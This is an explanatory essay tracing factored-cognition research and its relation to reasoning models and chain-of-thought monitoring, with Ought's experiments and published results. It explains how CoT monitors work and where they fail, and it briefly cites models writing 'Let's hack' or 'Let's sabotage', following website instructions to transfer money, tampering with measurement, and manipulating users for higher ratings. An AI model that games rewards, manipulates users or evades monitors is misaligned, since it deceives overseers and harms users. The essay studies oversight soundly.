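# The relevance of factored-cognition research after reasoning models and chain-of-thought monitoring

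## What factored cognition, reasoning models and chain-of-thought monitoring are

Factored cognition means splitting a hard piece of reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks and then combining the answers. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out the idea in 2018 and studied it first with groups of people and later with language models. The purpose was to help people supervise AI systems. If a system recommends an economic policy, for example, nobody can tell whether the policy is good just by reading the recommendation, and the results will take years to come in. But if the system reached its recommendation through short steps that each make sense on their own, people can examine the steps, with a different person for each one if necessary, instead of having to trust the recommendation as a whole.

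In September 2024, the AI company OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long passage of working, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Nobody tells it how to divide up the work. Laboratories have since begun to use software to check chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, which is called CoT monitoring. Now that models write out steps that nobody designed, it is disputed how much is left for factored-cognition research to do.

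### Where factored cognition came from

Training a machine-learning system requires a signal of how well it is doing. A program can compute that signal for the game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where no single person can do the job or judge how well a machine has done it. The method, iterated amplification, gets the signal from a person who breaks questions into smaller ones.

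In this method, a person, H, receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of X, the model being trained, answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers the original question, and X learns to predict the answers that H and the copies of X produce together. At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. But X soon learns to copy H's simplest answers, and H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H.

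Christiano and colleagues use decomposition only during training, and they expected that the finished model might solve the problem as a whole, by methods quite unlike H's. They tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for H. The model needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. This result is encouraging about how much human input the method would need, but, as the paper points out, it isn't evidence that people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

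Ought had already taken up that question. Paul Christiano sat on its board, and his amplification idea was circulating before the 2018 paper. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to work on a problem and 100 assistants as able as you are, each with 15 minutes of their own. Each assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on down. The question is what such a group could and could not work out.

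In a spring 2018 talk, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, described how to run something like this with real people. Each participant opens a workspace containing one question. They can answer it, take notes, or pose subquestions, which other participants answer in their own workspaces. Participants see only their own question and the answers that come back to them, and each has at most about 15 minutes. These limits make every participant worse at the job, but they are meant to ensure that every thought that affects the result is written down, so that a supervisor can inspect it and a machine can learn to imitate it.

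The aim was to apply machine learning to open-ended questions that come with no score, such as Stuhlmüller's example of whether to have a particular medical procedure. He said he was not entirely sure how to replace slow learning with explicit steps. A reader who has worked through the first half of a mathematics textbook, for example, has built up concepts and habits that make the next problem solvable, and someone new to the book with only 15 minutes lacks them. Ought ran experiments to find out how far thinking can be broken into explicit steps.

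Ought made a more general case in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end and judge by final results. At the other are process-based systems, which consist of parts and steps that people understand and supervise directly. Engineers relied on process when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had ever been in space, because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them. Ought preferred process-based systems for two reasons. Data on outcomes are hard or impossible to get for long-range forecasts and policy decisions. And a capable system that developers select for high scores will eventually find unwanted ways of scoring high, such as tampering with the measurement.

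On this account, building a process-based system requires reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks", and Ought equated that reduction with factored cognition. In its primer for language models, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought described the method as a prerequisite for making a model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise. The 2022 essay also concedes that end-to-end training had beaten the structured systems that researchers first built in computer vision and language processing. It adds that even a system that starts out with meaningful parts tends to lose them once someone tunes the whole for a better overall score.

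### One question answered in three ways

The question "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" shows what the splitting changes. It comes from HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions that Yang, Qi and colleagues introduced in *HOTPOTQA* (2018). Crowd workers wrote the questions so that answering them would usually take facts from more than one Wikipedia article. LostAlone's article names three members, Guster's names three founding members, and the dataset gives the answer as "yes".

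*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of prompting a language model, using yes-or-no questions from this set and questions from three others. The prompts give the model the question and the answer options but no articles, so it has to work from memory. The comparison depends on the model's context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next words.

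When prompted for a chain of thought, the model might write that LostAlone consisted of Steven Battelle, Alan Williamson and Mark Gibson, which makes three; that Guster consisted of Adam Gardner, Ryan Miller and Brian Rosenworcel, also three; and that the answer is therefore yes. Each word it writes becomes part of the context for the next, so when it counts Guster's members, the context already contains the original question, the two options and the number three. If the model is biased towards "yes" for some bad reason, the bias can affect the count, and the text will look the same as it would without the bias.

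CoT decomposition, a method named by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, puts this into question-and-answer form. The model writes and answers a subquestion about LostAlone, then does the same for Guster, and stops when it has what it needs. The result is easier to follow, but it is still one continuous piece of writing, and the model has all the earlier text in its context when it counts Guster's members.

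Factored decomposition is the strict form. The model reads the original question and lists subquestions, leaving blanks where a later one depends on an earlier answer. The experimenters' program then puts each subquestion to the model in a fresh context, without the original question. When the answers come back, the model fills in the blanks and continues. At the end it receives the original question again together with all the subquestions and answers, and an instruction to defer to them. Set out for the two bands, with the standing instructions and practice examples left aside, the contexts look like this:

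| Way of answering | What the model is doing | What its context contains |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | Counting Guster's members | The original question, the options, the count for LostAlone and all other reasoning so far |
| Subquestions in one context | Counting Guster's members | The original question, the options, the LostAlone subquestion with its answer, the Guster subquestion |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | Writing the subquestions | The original question and the options |
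| | Counting LostAlone's members | "How many members did the band LostAlone have?" |
| | Counting Guster's members | "How many members did the band Guster have?" |
| | Comparing | "Are 3 and 3 the same number?" |
| | Giving the final answer | The original question, the options, all three subquestions with their answers |

In the separate contexts, the model that counts Guster's members does not see that the user wants a comparison. If the user had added "I think the answer is no", the model would not see that remark either, unless a subquestion repeated it. One might therefore expect such reasoning to be more faithful, meaning that it better reflects what actually produced the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did measure a gain in faithfulness, with some loss of accuracy. In the final step, however, the model sees the original question again and may still disregard subanswers that conflict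 with the answer it is biased toward.

Isolation also requires each subquestion to include the context needed to answer it. "How many members did the other band have?" is clear within a chain of thought, but in a fresh context the model can't tell which band is meant, and its instructions tell it to reply "Unknown" if it lacks the information. The date can matter too. Guster started as a trio but now has four members, so a model that answers for the present day will say four, which changes the final answer to "no". Splitting the question doesn't supply a missing date, but it pairs the answer "four" with one short, self-contained question, so anyone who knows the band can challenge it without reading the rest. This is a very small example of the kind of supervision Ought wanted.

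### How reasoning models differ, and what a monitor does

The three methods above prompt an existing model, while developers create a reasoning model through further training. They start with a language model that has learned from a great deal of human writing. They give it problems whose final answers they can score, let it write a chain of thought and an answer, and adjust it so that the kind of writing that led to high scores becomes more likely. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), developers do not directly supervise the chain of thought in this phase. Training shapes it only through its contribution to a high-scoring answer.

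That is about as outcome-based as a system can be on Ought's spectrum, however much the text resembles a process. The 2022 essay discussed a comparable case, MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi. One part of MuZero looks like a model of the world, but because its developers trained all the parts together for reward, that part need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. A chain of thought has the advantage of being in words, but outcome-based training rewards steps that help produce the right outcome, whether or not a human supervisor would endorse them.

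The lack of supervision is an advantage for monitoring. When an ordinary language model writes a chain of thought on request, that text has been under the same training pressure as the rest of its output to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's chain of thought is under less of this pressure, so it may contain things that training would punish in a final answer, such as a plan to cheat. This puts CoT monitoring at odds with part of what Ought wanted, process supervision, which rewards the individual steps of the work. Korbak and colleagues allow that process supervision could make a model reason in safer ways, but they warn that it could also make the chain of thought a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

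Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect important reasoning to appear in the text, one stronger than the other. The stronger is that some reasoning cannot be done without it. A Transformer, the design that underlies nearly all leading language models, passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each fragment of text. It can bring a result from a high layer back down to a low one only by writing something and reading it again, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. The weaker reason is that models often write out their reasoning even on tasks that do not require it. The question about the two bands is probably one of these tasks. The model that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested answered 77% of its HotpotQA questions correctly with no written reasoning and 87% with a chain of thought, where guessing would give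 50%. When a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, a chain of thought that shows no problem is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

A CoT monitor is an automated system, often a second, less capable language model with suitable instructions, that reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The operator can then block the response, substitute a safer action, or have someone investigate. Monitors catch misbehaviour because it is often explicit in the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues cite chains of thought that contain "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and one that gives instructions on a website as the reason for transferring money. They recommend monitoring as an additional layer of safety, and caution that it will miss some misbehaviour.

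Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is a little older than its name. According to a history by Stanford AI Lab, in November 2023 Naihin and colleagues had a monitor read the "thoughts" of AutoGPT, an early program for letting a language model act on its own. Little followed until OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The term "CoT monitoring" first appeared in a paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues in March 2025. In July, Korbak and colleagues published a position paper with 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Stanford AI Lab says CoT monitoring reached production in 2026, almost exactly a year after the term appeared. This is unusually fast for a research topic, which helps explain why its relation to the older work is still unsettled.

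### Doing, checking and reading

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating three activities: splitting up a task to do it, splitting it up to check the work, and reading what a model wrote.

Factored decomposition does a task by splitting it into parts. Its particular strength is control over information. Whoever sets up the contexts can guarantee that the count for Guster did not depend on the count for LostAlone, regardless of how the model works internally. However, the system can only do tasks that can be completed by combining separate pieces of work.

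Checking can be split up even when the work itself was not. A model can answer the question about the bands in a single stream, after which one reviewer looks only at the claim about LostAlone, another only at the claim about Guster, and a third at whether the conclusion follows. Ought gave the example of a search engine, where someone deciding whether to trust a result can ask separately whether its author is an expert in the field, however the engine found the page. Splitting up the checking is a form of what researchers now call scalable oversight, methods by which weaker overseers judge work they could not judge unaided. Amplification can split up either the work or the checking. In the 2018 experiments, the split-up process produced answers for the model to imitate. For many important uses, however, Christiano and colleagues suspected that it would instead supply a reward, with the person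 and their helpers judging what the model had done by its own methods.

A CoT monitor reads the model's text as written and does not need to split anything. Its usefulness therefore depends on the model's monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer a stated property of the model's behaviour from the material it has. Designers cannot guarantee monitorability by arranging contexts, and a change in training can weaken it. CoT monitoring also has a narrower aim than factored cognition. A monitor may detect signs of cheating very well without establishing whether a recommended economic policy is any good, which was the kind of question Ought started with.

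Progress in one of these areas can therefore leave the others unchanged. If a single model reasons better in one stream than any system that divides the work, one reason for dividing it disappears, but people still need a way to check results that no single person can judge. The three current answers to how reasoning models and CoT monitoring affected factored-cognition research differ largely in which activity they treat as central.

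The first view is that reasoning models made factored-cognition research obsolete, because models trained on outcomes now work out for themselves how to tackle a hard problem, and this works better than any decomposition people design for them.

The second is that reasoning models and chain-of-thought monitoring absorbed factored-cognition research, because research on chains of thought has taken over its aim of getting machines to reason in ways people can see and supervise.

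The third is that they made it more important, because agents now produce more work than anyone can check all at once. Agents are models that act through tools over many steps and hand parts of the job to other model instances, called subagents.

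## The view that reasoning models made explicit decomposition obsolete

Explicit decomposition means deliberately splitting a task into stated subtasks instead of letting a model think in one stream. Since o1 appeared, developers have treated it as obsolete by giving whole problems to reasoning models, but few researchers have published an argument that these models make factored cognition obsolete. Most of the material that could support such an argument is older, and much of it comes from Ought, which wanted decomposition to succeed.

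### The argument from performance

Early language models often failed at problems whose parts they could solve. EleutherAI, a research collective, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions. At the shallowest level, GPT-3 got 15% right when it answered directly and 66% when it worked step by step. At three levels of nesting, it got 1.6% and 17%. Working step by step helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell quickly with depth because one wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong.

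On this evidence, hand-built structure compensated for weak models. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) give the same explanation in *Iterated Decomposition*, a paper from Ought. They judged that systems built from supervised steps were ahead at the time because models were too weak to complete a complex task in one call. They add that their own decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. If that is the source of the gain, a model that can read long texts and carry out long calculations unaided should need less structure.

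Explicit decomposition also requires someone to know a good way to divide the problem. Outcome-based training avoids this requirement because it can reinforce any procedure that leads to high-scoring answers, including ones no designer would have thought of. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes how the organisation set up its experiments as a game and expected good ways of splitting questions to emerge as more people tried to win, but they mostly didn't. Participants' strategies fitted the rules of that particular game too closely, and Ought's own staff also struggled to come up with better ones.

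Factoring also loses information between steps. Someone working in a single context can notice late on that an early step rested on a misreading, and go back. When the steps are separate, a later step has only the information that earlier ones passed on. In hardware design, for example, the best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, or to discover that the customer never needed the feature. An engineer who sees only the laser's specification won't find either solution. Teams get around this by constantly explaining things to each other until their members understand much of the same material, but strict factoring rules that out.

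The last step in the argument is that if decomposed systems perform worse or cost more, developers will deploy other systems, and the safety properties of decomposed systems won't protect anyone. Ought accepted that decomposed systems had to compete, and Reppert and colleagues worked on tools because they thought these systems might need them to stay competitive.

I find this last step the least secure because it treats any loss of performance as disqualifying, when the size of the loss and how the system is used both matter. A hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate system whose steps its doctors can inspect. A company selling a general-purpose assistant has much less reason to accept the same loss, and would probably reject a large one.

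### Ought's experiments on doing tasks in pieces

Ought's experiments with people are the main direct evidence on how much is lost when a task is split up. Ought (2018) covers two kinds of experiment. In the first, participants used Mosaic, an app for the tree of small workspaces that Stuhlmüller had described. Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, generally with 90 seconds per workspace.

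A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that limiting how much text a person could read and write would work better than limiting time, because the 90-second limit had made people frantic.

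In the second kind, Relay, participants worked one after another instead of in a tree. They tried to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematics and programming problems. Each person had ten minutes to work before passing notes to the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of them.

It's hard to know what caused this apparently severe failure. Some participants could not have solved these problems alone even with unlimited time. Strangers sometimes introduced bugs that later participants didn't find. Fifteen of the 40 problems also had fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work each. Ought called both series exploratory and said they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. The two series show more about overhead than about what is possible. Splitting the work made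 it far slower, even where Ought expected a group to succeed eventually.

The overhead of dividing a problem among workers matters less when the workers are copies of a model, since copies are easy to create and can work at the same time. But some overhead remains, and a reasoning model that solves the problem in one stream avoids it.

### From splitting the work to splitting the checking

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, in which people did a task in pieces, to factored evaluation, in which they split up the job of judging an answer someone else had produced. For instance, instead of asking a group to list the nouns in a sentence, the experimenters would ask whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

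Ought gave four reasons:

- If experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them as they are. Ought applied this explicitly to machine-learning systems trained end to end, provided that people can evaluate what those systems produce.
- Checking is often easier than doing, as with a completed Sudoku.
- Interesting tasks needed enormous trees of subquestions. Ought could have experts answer whole branches and let adversaries pick the branches where splitting seemed likeliest to fail, but that was already close to factored evaluation.
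- A demonstration shows a model what to do without showing how bad each departure from it would be. A model that can't copy the demonstration exactly needs some measure of better and worse, and evaluation supplies one.

So more than five years before o1, Ought had largely given up the claim that people should do hard tasks by decomposing them. Its first reason resembles the argument from performance, but it led Ought to change what it decomposed.

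The new experiments tested whether a weak judge could supervise stronger experts. The judge had to decide what a reviewer on the music website Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it, one honest and the other trying to get a plausible wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between the two experts' replies. Neither expert could lie about what the review contained or where a quotation appeared in it.

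By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. The trees of subquestions grew here too, and in an extreme case 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the original question.

Ought then simplified the design and published the results (Ought, 2020). An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

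The experimenters collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments, each in three versions. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| What the judges had | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

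With the full argument, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is better than chance, but the experimenters chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, to catch as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Other cut-offs gave much worse results, and one lowered accuracy to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The results also don't show that adding subclaims worked better than quotations alone, so they leave open whether deeper splitting helps.

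The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim held that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The full review made it clear that these were insults for immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the evidence was scattered through the text and no short quotation could show it. In other cases, the judges failed to notice that evidence for part of a claim was missing. Ought proposed allowing explanations as well as quotations in rebuttals, and building larger trees, but had not tried either.

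The argument from performance relies on this same loss of information, which here affected people who were checking an argument. So using decomposition to check work rather than do it doesn't automatically avoid the problem.

### Elicit and the forecast of 2023

Ought then moved further from pure research. LessWrong's *Ought*, an index of forum posts about the organisation, lists a November 2020 announcement of its forecasting work and a December 2020 call for people to test a GPT-3-based research assistant. The assistant became Elicit, which Ought describes as a tool for finding academic papers, asking questions about them and summarising their findings.

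Ought kept using decomposition inside the product. Reppert and colleagues describe how a developer starts with a simple division of a task and runs it on examples with known answers. The developer checks the intermediate results to find the step that fails, then splits that step further or otherwise repairs it. To identify the placebo used in a medical trial, for example, the first version finds the most relevant section of the paper and looks for the answer there. If that fails, a later version can first list the experiments in the paper and then look for the answer for each one.

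On papers held back for testing, this raised accuracy over simpler programs that split the work less, from 25% to 65% on the placebo task, from 53% to 70% in judging whether participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. These are large gains on real tasks, and they show that explicit decomposition was useful in 2023. But the developers always had the correct answers, so the results provide little evidence about supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer independently, which was Ought's original reason for wanting decomposition.

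The same paper contains the forecast that best supports the view that decomposition is obsolete. It predicts that, without scalable infrastructure for process supervision, outcome-based training will "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". The paper does not welcome this, because it shares the worries about outcome-based systems that Ought set out in 2022.

The condition matters because Reppert and colleagues also expected better models to make process supervision more feasible. They had already built some of the infrastructure they called for, including a tool for inspecting a program's intermediate results. A more capable model gets each small step right more often, and it might eventually find and repair the failing steps itself. Better models therefore help both process supervision and outcome-based training, and the forecast depends on which they help more. The strong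 outcome-trained models that arrived in 2024 fit the forecast, but confirming it requires comparing them with decomposed systems built from equally good models.

### Wentworth's critique and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more sweeping objection in August 2022, four months after Ought's essay on supervising process, in a LessWrong post titled "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment". He argues against the hope that people, or models imitating people, can solve hard problems by delegating small pieces to one another. He says the post conveys his intuitions, some of which are harsher than his considered opinion.

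He argues that people have already tested this hope in daily life. A system where everyone has a few minutes and passes subproblems down is a bureaucracy, and bureaucracies do badly even when their members are honest and trying to help. He thinks coordination and good interfaces between people's work are scarce, and that adding staff provides neither.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants and the lawyer knows the law, but together they will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. Wentworth thinks people still have no good general solution to this problem, though they have had centuries and strong financial reasons to find one.

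He also reports a participant's account of Relay, in which people spent their turns catching up on the shared document, repeated one another's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This is second-hand, and Ought's published account doesn't describe how the four successes came about. But if the participant is right, even those successes didn't come from decomposition.

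An obvious reply is that companies would hardly hire thousands of people if dividing work didn't help. Wentworth agrees that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person can, but he doubts that they can when no individual is allowed to do a large part of the job. He grants that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. For alignment, though, he thinks the method has to work on nearly every subproblem, because a single one that people can't divide without missing something crucial could make the whole solution fail.

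The better replies question the comparison with human organisations. Copies of one model need not have competing interests. Designers can also work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that if so much depends on the protocol, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people first.

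He was less impressed by the suggestion that common purpose removes the difficulty. In his experience, startups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing still had plenty of coordination problems. He also described how a very large tree could go wrong without bad intentions at any level. If people at each level pass on what seems important to them, the answers that reach the top will be the most striking or persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

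Another reply is that Relay's poor results do little to settle the dispute over decomposition, because an optimist and a pessimist both expected them. One of Wentworth's critics predicted them before anyone played. This critic expected that splitting one of the puzzles would slow the work more than fiftyfold, which would have required about 1,500 participants, but still thought decomposition was worth pursuing with longer turns and better protocols.

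I think Wentworth is right that decomposition isn't a general method for human thinking, and that its supporters had paid too little attention to how organisations fail. He is less convincing on systems of identical models, where his evidence is mostly analogy. The exchange also took place before reasoning models, when someone who gave up on decomposition had no comparable way to get a machine to work through a long problem. Reasoning models now provide one, so it is much easier to act on Wentworth's conclusion without first settling the argument.

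### Doing a task and checking it

Even if a reasoning model working in a single chain of thought beat every system that splits the work into separate steps, at every task, people would still need a way to tell which of its answers are good. Long-range forecasts and economic policy recommendations get harder to judge as the model improves, because fewer people can follow its work unaided.

Ought already gave this reply in 2019 when it explained why it was changing direction. It recommended using end-to-end systems wherever people can evaluate the output, and putting the effort into evaluation.

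Competition also affects decomposition differently when it is used for checking. Doing a task in pieces makes the answer worse if information is lost between them, whereas splitting up a separate check leaves the model free to do the task in its own way. The check adds cost and delay, but a company can limit both by checking only the riskiest answers, or a sample. Errors in the check matter more if developers train the model on its verdicts, since the model may then learn to produce work whose flaws the judges miss.

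Wentworth's demand that nearly every problem be divisible is also somewhat less compelling here. A check that works on only some kinds of answer is still useful if it correctly flags the ones it can't assess. Ought's judges often didn't notice when they couldn't assess an answer. For example, they accepted the claim about high-school activists without realising that they lacked the context to judge it.

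The reply therefore shows that the question still matters, but does not answer it. Those who call decomposition obsolete can fairly say that Ought's checking experiments were brittle, and that a single capable reviewer who reads everything might do better than a crowd who each see one step. Ought's 2020 experiment compared arguments of different depths, all judged one step at a time. It did not compare split checking with a reviewer who saw the whole argument, and a reasoning model's success at doing tasks does not show which kind of checking works better.

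## The view that chain-of-thought research took over the programme

On this view, factored cognition no longer needs its own research programme, because people who study chains of thought now pursue its aims with better models. This implies that the newer work grew out of the older, which is about half right. It also implies that a developer who adopts CoT monitoring today gets most of what Ought wanted. That is wrong in an important respect, because Ought wanted training to reward good steps, while the people who promote CoT monitoring want developers to be very cautious about rewarding steps at all.

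### Whether one grew out of the other

Process supervision is the clearest link from factored cognition to chain-of-thought research. In their 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of training on a natural-language task. They cite the Ought essay as an earlier use of the distinction. In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI published a larger study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They cite the same essay when they argue that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards an acceptable chain of thought.

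Some of these people later worked on monitoring. Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, led the March 2025 paper in which the term "CoT monitoring" first appeared, and he is a senior author of the position paper by Korbak and colleagues. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the OpenAI study, endorsed the position paper. Its other authors include Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper; Owain Evans, who commented on a draft of Ought's essay; and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Uesato's study and on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue in front of a judge.

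Tamera Lanham provides another link. In August 2022 she proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", in which a language model reasons in text and overseers check the text. According to Stanford AI Lab, she suggested automated tools that would scan a deployed model's reasoning for anything its overseers disapproved of, which is essentially CoT monitoring under another name. Within a day, a comment under her post linked to Ought's essay. Lanham then joined Anthropic and in July 2023 announced two papers on faithfulness, one of them the decomposition study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Her announcement, Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, also links to Ought's essay.

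Stanford AI Lab traces CoT monitoring to different sources. Its history attributes the idea of monitoring to a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, who pointed out that tests on fixed cases can miss rare failures that appear only in real use, and that people can monitor a model better if its outputs faithfully represent what it understands. The practice of writing reasons before an answer comes from research on language processing. In 2017 Ling and colleagues had models generate rationales for mathematical word problems, and in 2018 Camburu and colleagues built models that gave an explanation before making a prediction. They hoped this would give people more confidence that a correct prediction had been made for the right reasons. None of this work divided a problem among separate workers.

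The Stanford history credits Lanham's post but mentions neither Ought nor factored cognition. I don't read much into the omission. The history tries to identify who first monitored chains of thought, which Ought never did, and it suggests that the idea arose in informal conversations that nobody can now reconstruct. Shared authorship is also weak evidence, because AI safety was a small field and many projects had people in common.

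The citations are better evidence, but only for the fairly narrow claim that Ought's argument influenced research on process supervision and that some of the same people went on to study monitoring. Monitoring might well have developed without Ought. Stanford AI Lab suggests that monitoring needed models like o1. Days after OpenAI announced o1, a review by Sprague and colleagues found that writing out a chain of thought had mostly not helped earlier models outside mathematics, logic and coding. There was little reason to search those chains for dangerous plans if models could do most things just as well without them.

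### What carried over

Factored-cognition research and chain-of-thought research both aim for reasoning in words that a person can follow, and both must check whether the words reflect what the model is doing. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that, except in strictly modular systems, most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network and never appear in the text. In 2023, Anthropic proposed ways to measure this and found that models sometimes use their written reasoning and sometimes ignore it, depending on the task and the size of the model. Korbak and colleagues recommend similar tests for monitoring. An experimenter can alter a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

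Chain-of-thought research did not keep factored cognition's separate contexts, or its steps that people choose or endorse. A monitor also looks for different things than Ought did. One model that Uesato and colleagues trained had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. A monitor that looks for signs of cheating should let this pass, since the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. But someone who wanted to rely on the reasoning would have to reject it, and this is the kind of error Ought most needed to catch.

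The gap may narrow if future monitors question the agent instead of only reading what it wrote, which Korbak and colleagues suggest as a direction for research on better monitors. Such monitors would be closer to the judges in Ought's evaluation experiments, but the goal would still be to detect misbehaviour.

### The earlier case for rewarding good steps

In 2022 and 2023, process supervision looked like a way to make models both safer and more accurate. Uesato and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the solutions with correct answers for faulty steps. They called the share of these solutions with at least one faulty step the trace error.

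At the process end of the range, the model learned to imitate complete worked solutions. At the outcome end, its prompt contained only five worked examples. It then wrote many solutions, and the experimenters trained it on those that reached the right answer. Some versions added a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. The experimenters used it to choose among 96 attempts at each problem, and in some cases to train the first model further.

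| How the model learned | How the experimenters chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From correct final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From worked solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
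| From worked solutions, then a reward model trained on step labels | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| From worked solutions, then a reward model trained on final answers | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The two ways of learning produced nearly equal final-answer accuracy. Learning from final answers required far less human work, but the reasoning it produced was noticeably worse. The trace error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row could be anywhere from 7.9%, if a step counts as faulty only when both raters object, to 31.7%, if one objection is enough.

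The last two rows are surprising because a reward model trained only on final answers did as well as one trained on people's judgments of each step. Its outputs matched those judgments more often (85%) than they matched the labels it was trained on (77%), probably because recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

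They used a similar case to explain why process supervision might be safer. Suppose developers train an assistant to maximise its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If the developers instead base the reward for each action only on the user's rating of that action, steering people brings the assistant no extra reward. Training would then not encourage steering, although it might still happen.

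Lightman and colleagues argued that feedback on each step of a model's reasoning improves performance. They had people label the steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, which produced about 800,000 labels. They then trained a reward model based on GPT-4 to predict the labels, and scored each solution by the predicted probability that every step was correct. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem yielded a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

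The two reward models were trained on very different sets of solutions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of step labels. A smaller experiment that held the solutions fixed also favoured step labels. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers give up to use a safer method, and here the safer method performed better. If that had held generally, it would have answered much of the argument from performance, because competition would have pushed developers towards process supervision.

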